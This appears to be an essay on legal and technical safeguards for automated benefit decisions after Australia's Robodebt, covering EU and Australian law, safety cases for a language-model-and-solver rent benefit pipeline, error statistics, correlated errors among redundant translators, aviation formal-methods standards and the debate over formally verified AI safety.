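The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Robodebt reclaimed benefits, but the Act probably wouldn't have covered it because, according to the Act's preamble, software that only carries out rules written by people isn't an AI system. The preamble also says that AI can include systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, so it is less clear how the Act treats a solver with handwritten rules. A pipeline in which a language model reads people's applications would almost certainly count as an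 AI system.

The developer of a high-risk system must manage its risks, document how it works, test its accuracy and build in logging. The developer must also design the system so that the people overseeing it can disregard or reverse its output. The agency using the system must assign competent people to oversee it and must assess its effects on fundamental rights before putting it into use.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027 at the latest for uses such as benefits, so an agency should check which date is in force before making plans.

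Article 86 of the Act gives people the right to a clear explanation of the main elements of a decision and of the AI system's role in it. A derivation could supply the main elements, but the agency would have to add that a language model had translated the rules or picked out the facts, and say whether anyone had checked its work. The article provides only an explanation, so a person who wants the decision changed still needs the GDPR or a national right of appeal.

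### Australia's unfinished reforms

Australian policy on automated decisions covers more than AI. Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a chapter of a Senate committee report, notes that the term includes traditional systems that calculate a payment by a formula. The Royal Commission recommended a consistent legal framework for all such systems, with a clear path to review, a plain-language explanation of how each system works, and a way for independent experts to examine its rules and algorithms. It also recommended a body with the power to audit these systems.

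More than three years later, this framework doesn't exist. The Attorney-General's Department held a consultation on it that ended in January 2025, and Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026) reports that the government put it on a list of priorities in July 2026. In September, independent MP Kate Chaney introduced her own bill. According to the summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require agencies to assess risks and explain automated decisions to the people affected, and would generally bar them from automating discretionary judgments. A derivation turned into plain English could provide much of that explanation. But The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* reported that the government had still not committed to such safeguards.

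HopgoodGanim Lawyers' *The looming December 2026 privacy changes* explains that, from December 10, 2026, privacy policies will have to cover the use of personal information in automated decisions with significant effects, even if the program is ordinary software or a person makes the final decision. This duty applies to general policies, so a derivation in Mia's case would be neither required nor enough to comply. An agency could probably comply by disclosing that it compares tax records with reported income, without mentioning the averaging.

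Australians can already request written reasons for many federal decisions, including the findings of fact and the evidence behind them. A derivation would help here too, but it would have to include what evidence the agency had that earnings were steady, and in Mia's case it had none.

Kate Chaney MP complains in *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026) that new systems for aged care and disability support leave people little capacity to override the computer. In its drafting advice, the *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks agencies to consider whether a decision that replaces an automated one can itself go to independent review.

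### Disputing the rule as well as the facts

Robodebt's letters invited people to dispute the facts. Mia could have sent in payslips and bank statements, and her debt would have disappeared. The rule would have stayed the same, and the next person with irregular earnings would have received the same letter. To dispute the rule, Mia needs to see each step of the derivation with its source:

| Step | Source | What Mia could object to |
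|---|---|---|
| Income for the year is A$26,000 | tax record | the amount or the dates of the job |
| Income in every fortnight is A$1,000 | encoded rule, with the section of the Act it is meant to express | the Act requires the income actually earned in that fortnight |
| Benefit due is A$100 per fortnight | encoded rule, with its section | the rate or the threshold |
| Debt is A$5,850 | payment records and the steps above | nothing, since the arithmetic is right |

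Only the objection to the second step reveals what was wrong with Robodebt. Few recipients could make it without help, because it requires reading the Act. A letter that cites a section number can also make a bad rule look authoritative. These are good reasons to publish the encoded rules, as the Royal Commission recommended. Lawyers and welfare groups could then test the rules on invented people like Mia and look for results that contradict the Act, without waiting for someone to receive a false debt.

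The person who hears the objection must also have the power to set the rule aside. A reviewer who can only correct the facts and run the program again would confirm that Mia's yearly income is A$26,000, and the program would return A$5,850 again.

Mia's success would not help anyone else unless the agency changed the rule, and the 29 tribunal decisions show that an agency might leave the rule in place. The Royal Commission therefore recommended that agencies tell senior officials about tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions, and that the tribunal's successor publish important first-level decisions on social security. It also recommended that the agency generally stop collecting a debt while the person disputes it. Carney concludes in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that recent and planned reforms would protect individuals better but do little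 about the structural causes of such failures.

Once an agency accepts that an encoded rule is wrong, it can correct the rule in one place and search its records for everyone affected. This is easier than finding a misreading that thousands of officials each applied in their own way. But correcting the rule doesn't always give the right amounts. The tax records Robodebt used don't show what people earned each fortnight, so the corrected rule would need facts the agency never collected.

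## Arguing that a pipeline is safe enough for high-stakes decisions

An appeal can correct a wrong decision only after somebody has received it, so an agency should have good reasons to expect few wrong decisions before it uses software to grant or refuse benefits. Operators of nuclear plants and railways set out such reasons in a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Researchers now also discuss safety cases for the most capable AI models, for instance in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026).

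A safety case has a top claim, which its authors divide into sub-claims that people can check one at a time. They give evidence for each sub-claim and should also name its *defeaters*, the discoveries that would make them withdraw it.

### A safety case for a rent benefit

Suppose an agency pays a rent benefit to people on low incomes. A language model has translated the rules into logic, and lawyers have corrected the translation. For each application, a second model extracts the facts from payslips and the tenancy agreement, and a solver works out whether the applicant qualifies. The agency wants the pipeline to decide alone whenever it reaches a clear verdict and to pass the rest to an official.

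```
Stated use:  first applications from employees who rent alone
Top claim:   of the decisions that the pipeline issues on its own,
             at most 1 in 1,000 conflicts with the law
```

The use is narrow because a good record with employees is weak evidence about self-employed people, whose income is harder to establish. The figure of 1 in 1,000 is a political choice. One way to justify it would be to measure how often officials get the same decisions wrong.

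| Sub-claim | Evidence for it | Defeaters |
|---|---|---|
| **Rules:** the formal rules match the law | lawyers compare every provision with its rule; welfare groups try invented cases | an exception that has no rule; a tribunal that rejects the agency's reading |
| **Facts:** the extracted facts are true of the applicant | officials check a random sample of real applications against other records | a new payslip format; a yearly figure in place of a monthly one |
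| **Checker:** the verdict follows from the rules and facts | a second solver rechecks each derivation | a bug that lets a false conclusion through |
| **Abstention:** the pipeline passes on every case it can't settle | a trial with applications that it ought to pass on | a confident decision about a couple or a self-employed person |
| **Human review:** officials find and correct wrong decisions | officials catch errors that the agency has planted | officials who confirm nearly everything, or who may not set a rule aside |
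| **Change of law:** the rules match the law in force | every rule has a start date, and the agency reruns its tests after each amendment | a court ruling that changes the meaning of an unchanged text |

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) divides the sub-claim about rules into two obligations. *Coverage* requires that every relevant requirement appear in the formal policy, and *faithfulness* requires that each rule be justified by a requirement. A forgotten exception for students would violate coverage. Robodebt's averaging rule violated faithfulness, because nothing in the Act justified it. The paper's pipeline numbers the requirements, which exposes any that have no rule. It also compares the formal policy's decisions with those of a language model that reads the English. An agency should give that comparison little weight, since the model that translated the law and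 the model that reads it may misread it in the same way.

The checker is probably the easiest part to defend, although it does need defending, since Lean's kernel has had bugs. The agency still shouldn't call its decisions "formally verified". *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) describes a comparable workflow for software and says that it isn't end-to-end verification, because some of the translations have no formal guarantee.

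Abstention makes the top claim easier to meet but leaves more work for officials. If the pipeline abstained on nine applications in ten, roughly the share of answers that ARc did not approve in its main test, the agency would save little. The officials would also be left with the hardest applications.

A low number of appeals is poor evidence that human reviewers catch a pipeline's errors. Many people who received Robodebt letters couldn't tell that the letters were wrong. A better test is to plant errors and count how many the reviewers catch. The planted errors should resemble the pipeline's real mistakes, because an official who notices a misspelled name may not notice a missing exception.

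The evidence also goes out of date. When the law is amended, earlier tests no longer count for the rules affected. Earlier tests of how the language model translates facts no longer count if the supplier replaces the model with a newer one, even one that is better on average.

### How the error rates combine

Suppose that 98 percent of applications involve only faithful rules, and that the model extracts the facts correctly for 95 percent. If the two kinds of error are independent, the share of answers that rest on sound inputs is

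```
0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931
```

or about 93 percent. Independence matters surprisingly little here. If the errors never fall on the same application, the share is 93.0 percent, and if they overlap as much as possible, it is 95 percent.

Unsound inputs don't always lead to a wrong decision. If the model misreads a payslip by $10, the decision doesn't change for an applicant whose income is far below the limit. But if all of the remaining 7 percent led to wrong decisions, the error rate would be 70 times the 1 in 1,000 that the top claim allows. If officials caught four in five of these errors, the rate would still be 1.4 percent. They would have to catch 98.6 percent to meet the claim.

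If the 98 percent is the share of individual rules translated faithfully, and an application depends on ten of them, the chance that all ten are right is 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 82 percent, assuming independence. Studies of translation usually report a score per formula, which can make a pipeline look much better than it is.

Errors in extracted facts are somewhat scattered, but an error in a rule affects the same kind of person every time, as Robodebt's income averaging did with people whose earnings varied. An agency could meet its top claim overall while wrongly deciding nearly every application from seasonal workers, so it should make the claim separately for each group that the rules treat differently.

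### What a test without mistakes can show

If a pipeline fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95 percent confidence limit is the rate at which such a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05,   so   p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)
```

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Example |
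|---|---|---|
| 18 | 15% | the incorrect answers in ARc's airline test |
| 20 | 14% | the answers that ARc approved in that test |
| 62 | 4.7% | all answers in that test |
| 299 | 1% | |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | |

With vetted rules, ARc approved no incorrect answers in the 62 airline tests, but that result is compatible with false approvals on up to 4.7 percent of all answers. Only 18 of the tests had incorrect answers for ARc to refuse, so it could still approve up to 15 percent of incorrect answers. A passenger who has just received an approved answer would want to know how many approvals are wrong, and that could be up to 14 percent.

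Even these limits are optimistic, because the tests weren't a random sample of passengers' questions and the experts could use most of the tests while revising the rules. If we count only the third of the tests that the experts held out, about 21, the limit on false approvals among all answers rises from 4.7 to 13 percent.

Showing a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,700 with one failure. A benefits agency could do this by running the pipeline alongside its officials for a few months, without issuing the pipeline's decisions, and having experts judge a random sample of them. At an hour per application, judging 3,000 would take one expert nearly two years.

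The experts' answers would also have to be very reliable. Two annotators of confidentiality agreements disagreed on 19 percent of the labels, even with written guidelines. If experts judge 1 in 100 applications incorrectly, the trial can't reliably tell a pipeline that fails 1 time in 1,000 from one that fails several times as often. The agency could have several experts review every case where the pipeline and the first expert disagree, but it would also need to recheck some cases where they agree.

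Random samples are also useful for the sub-claim about rules. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) drew 50 steps at random from the 1,075 that Z3 had accepted and compared each formula with its English claim, regardless of the solver's verdict. A random sample is better evidence than hand-picked examples, but even if a sample of 50 contains no mistakes, nearly 6 percent of all the formulas could be unfaithful.

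Testing alone cannot show that some systems are safe enough. A common target for the worst aircraft failures is at most one per billion flight hours, and confirming that rate with 95% confidence would take about 340,000 years of failure-free operation. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical methods cannot establish such rates. They reach the same conclusion for systems that run several versions of a program, because no experiment can show that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

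### Why agreeing translations can all be wrong

Redundant translation looks like an easy way to improve on these numbers. If three translators are each wrong 5 percent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be wrong in only one of 8,000 cases. Engineers have long hoped to make software more reliable in the same way, through *N-version programming*, in which several teams each write a program from the same specification and the system follows the majority. This used to be expensive, but *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people are experimenting with it again now that language models write programs cheaply.

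Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) is the classic test of the idea. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers ran each program on a million random inputs and compared its results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 percent of the inputs.

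If the programs failed independently at these rates, more than one would be expected to fail on about 127 of the million inputs. More than one failed on 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight failed on two of those. The shared faults that the researchers examined first all involved programs from both universities, so copying between classmates doesn't explain them.

One of the faults was in the check for whether three points lie on a straight line, which they do if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case, which was easy to overlook even though the specification was clear. Different translators of a statute may well miss the same exception for the same reason.

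Knight and Leveson had tested only one problem, and they claimed only that voting may help less than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

Language models share errors too. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered incorrectly. On one leaderboard of 71 models, the two chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company shared more errors. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so choosing the best three models may not produce a diverse group. Language models used as judges tended to overrate models weaker than themselves, because they marked a wrong answer as right whenever they would have given it too.

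*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 90.5 percent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which one. The comparison is a little unfair to voting, since the 15 included some weak models. A few questions depended on documents that the models hadn't received.

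Wrong translations should coincide less often than wrong answers in such a test, because the test has only three wrong options while a formula can be wrong in countless ways. They still coincide far too often for the error rates to be multiplied. With a single translation, ARc approved 27 of 558 incorrect answers, or 4.8 percent. If three translations erred independently at that rate, the expected number of false approvals would be 0.06. When three translations had to agree, Bayless and colleagues counted 10 false approvals, some of them probably due to the unvetted rules that all three translations shared.

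The agency can therefore use agreement as a filter, but it has to measure how often unanimous translations are wrong, which again takes thousands of trials.

### What aviation standards ask of a proof

Aviation has rules for when a proof may count as evidence. Developers of software for civil aircraft follow a standard called DO-178C, and its supplement DO-333 covers formal methods. In 2010, members of the group that was drafting the supplement described what it would require. Most of the points that Brown, Delseny and colleagues made in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context* carry over to the rent benefit:

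| Requirement for aircraft software | Equivalent for the rent benefit |
|---|---|
| The formal statement is a "conservative representation" of the informal requirement. | Lawyers confirm that no rule grants or refuses more than the law allows. |
| The analysis never reports a property as true when it may be false. | The solver doesn't confirm conclusions that don't follow. |
| Developers verify every assumption behind the analysis. | Officials check, for example, that applicants send in *all* their payslips. |
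| The requirements specify an output for all input conditions. | Every possible applicant gets a grant, a refusal or a referral to an official. |
| Outputs don't depend on inputs in unintended ways. | An applicant's postcode has no influence unless the law mentions it. |

A solver can help with the last two by searching for an applicant whom no rule covers, or for two applicants who differ only in postcode and get different decisions. Brown and colleagues also point out that a proof covers every case of a requirement but doesn't reveal whether somebody forgot a requirement. Developers must still test the finished program, however much they have proved.

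NASA's *DO-333 Case Studies* illustrate such evidence by applying three kinds of formal method to a flight guidance system, though they are not a complete certification.

A companion standard, DO-330, also requires evidence for tools. If a tool replaces a step in the process and nobody checks its output, developers have to *qualify* it, which means showing that it is fit for its purpose. According to NASA's *DO-330 Case Studies*, formal tools had rarely been qualified, so NASA had contractors simulate the qualification of three of them between 2014 and 2016.

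By this standard, the language model that extracts facts in the rent-benefit pipeline would need to be qualified, because nobody checks those facts before a decision goes out. The model that drafted the formal rules wouldn't, since lawyers check them. A language model probably couldn't qualify, because a qualified tool has to meet stated requirements reliably and the model's developers can't explain or predict all of its mistakes. The practical solution is to check the extracted facts, for instance by comparing the income with the tax record.

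### Rules that err in a known direction

The word "conservative" in the aviation guidance is useful because a translation can be conservative without being perfect. A rule can differ from the law and still be safe if it errs on the side of caution.

Robodebt's data provide an example. Suppose that, as in Mia's case, a benefit falls only if someone earns more than A$100 in a fortnight, and that the agency has nothing but the yearly total:

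```
Sufficient:  income for the year ≤ 100
Intended:    income ≤ 100 in each of the 26 fortnights
Necessary:   income for the year ≤ 2,600
```

If the first line is true, the intended condition must be true, since nobody can earn more in a fortnight than in the whole year. If the last line is false, the intended condition must be false, because the person earned more than A$100 in at least one fortnight. Between A$100 and A$2,600, the yearly total doesn't determine whether the condition holds, so the agency has to ask for payslips. Even above A$2,600, the total doesn't show which fortnights were over the limit, so it can't establish a debt.

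*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) automates the search for such pairs. A language model writes several formulas for a requirement, and a solver orders them from strict to loose. For example, if all requests to a payment service "must be authenticated", the strictest formulas demand a certificate plus a second safeguard, a looser one demands only the certificate, and the loosest accepts any valid credential. To find a sufficient formula, the method starts with a strict one that meets the requirement and moves to a looser one only if a language model confirms that the additional cases meet it too. A violation can get through only if the model wrongly confirms those cases, because wrongly rejecting them leaves the formula stricter than necessary, which is inconvenient but safe.

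Experts judged the results for 20 security properties. The method's formulas were all safe, while a majority vote among the translations chose an unsafe formula for five properties. When the same language model judged each formula as a whole, without the ordering, it chose an unsafe formula in a quarter of cases and rejected every formula in another 30 percent. Twenty successes are still consistent with a failure rate of 14 percent. Among 152 further requirements, Acar and Goldweber confirmed at least three unsafe choices.

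The agency could grant the rent benefit to anyone who meets a sufficient formula, refuse anyone who fails a necessary one, and send everyone else to an official. Its abstentions would then come with a reason that people can inspect, instead of a confidence score.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, want developers to give this kind of evidence for powerful AI systems in general. In their proposal, a *world model* describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world, a *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that other people can check. They argue that society already holds critical infrastructure to high safety standards and that AI systems may soon be just as critical. They conclude that, above certain levels of risk or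 capability, developers should have to demonstrate safety before they proceed.

The rent-benefit pipeline resembles a small version of this idea, with the law as its specification. It needs hardly any world model because the law defines most of what matters. An AI system that designs medicines or runs a power grid would need a very large one.

In his essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson objects mainly to the world model. He argues that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, it would be very hard to get data about the starting conditions that are accurate enough for strong guarantees. Engineers have known about these limits for decades, and Dickson is puzzled that prominent supporters of formal verification mostly dismiss them.

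In a reply to the essay, Steve Omohundro, one of those supporters, agreed with most of its specific points but not with its conclusion. He accepted that the rare use of formal methods so far is some evidence of serious difficulties. But he thought past experience would be a poor guide, because he expected AI to become much better at mathematics within a decade and adversaries to become much more powerful.

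Gödel's completeness theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that hold in every situation the axioms allow. It therefore doesn't support another argument for the proposal, that a system that really is safe must have a proof of its safety. A safe system may have no such proof if the axioms are too weak, and a dangerous system can have a flawless one if the axioms leave out a way to cause harm. So the theorem doesn't answer Dickson's objection that nobody has the right axioms.

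Two talks published by FAR.AI take opposing views on how much AI safety can rely on formal proof. *Provably Safe AI* describes a small neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated procedure worked out the network's algorithm and rewrote it in Python, and a proof in Dafny then showed that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training. The speaker calls this a toy example, but concludes that the law should forbid artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds, as it forbids selling untested drugs. *Formal Verification is Overrated* responds to proposals for proving that a molecule is harmless, which the speaker considers "wildly past the state of the art" because biologists don't know what much of our RNA does. The speaker welcomes verified software, but not as a substitute for other work on AI safety.

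Since then, Omohundro's forecast about mathematics has held up well. AI systems have produced proofs about 123 software libraries and the Signal protocol, a scale few people expected in 2024. Some of this work now concerns AI agents. *LEANGUARD* (2026), for example, puts a gate between an agent and its tools, where a procedure verified in Lean decides whether a policy permits each action. Its guarantees cover only the policy as formalized, and they depend on inputs that the gate has to trust.

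These proofs are all about programs, protocols and policies, which people have defined exactly. None needs a model of a living cell, so they don't weaken Dickson's objection about such models. His point about starting conditions applies even to a benefits office, as Robodebt's missing data on fortnightly earnings shows.

### Finding errors, advising an official and deciding alone

How much evidence an agency needs depends on what happens to the pipeline's output.

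| Use | What the agency has to show | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors in past decisions | officials find more errors per hour with it than without it | officials check the flagged files and an equal number of random ones |
| Advising an official | officials with its advice make fewer wrong decisions than officials without it | a randomized trial, with some planted errors |
| Deciding alone | wrong decisions are rare enough for every group of applicants | thousands of expert-checked cases, plus support for all six sub-claims |

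A tool for finding errors can be useful even if it is inaccurate. Suppose 50 of 1,000 past decisions are wrong, and the tool flags half of those along with 10 percent of the correct ones. That makes 25 real errors and 95 false alarms. An official who reviews all 120 flagged files finds 25 errors, but would find only about 6 in 120 files chosen at random. The main danger is that people begin to treat the other 880 files as correct, although 25 of them are wrong.

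Robodebt's data matching would have been acceptable if it had been used as a reason for an officer to examine a file rather than as proof of a debt.

If the pipeline advises an official, the right measure is how accurately officials decide with and without it, not the pipeline's own accuracy. Officials may catch its mistakes, or they may stop reading the file carefully and miss things they would otherwise have noticed. Only this comparison can show which effect is larger. If the advice cut the error rate from 4 to 2 percent, a trial would need about 1,100 applications in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Planted errors are still necessary, because the advice could improve the officials' arithmetic while leading all of them to accept the same misread rule.

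For decisions made without an official, the agency needs 3,000 trials for each group its claim covers. If seasonal workers file 2 percent of applications, a random sample would need 150,000 applications to include 3,000 of theirs, so the agency would have to select additional cases from that group. It could also start by automating only grants, since a mistaken refusal can make someone lose their home, while a mistaken grant costs the agency money. But a mistaken grant also harms the recipient if the agency later demands the money back, so the safety case would have to cover what happens to these recipients.

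An agency can collect the evidence while officials still make the decisions. If experts checked 300 applications a month and found no failures, the agency would reach 3,000 after ten months. If a court reinterpreted the income rule in the ninth month, the agency would have to correct the rule and restart the count for every applicant the rule affects.
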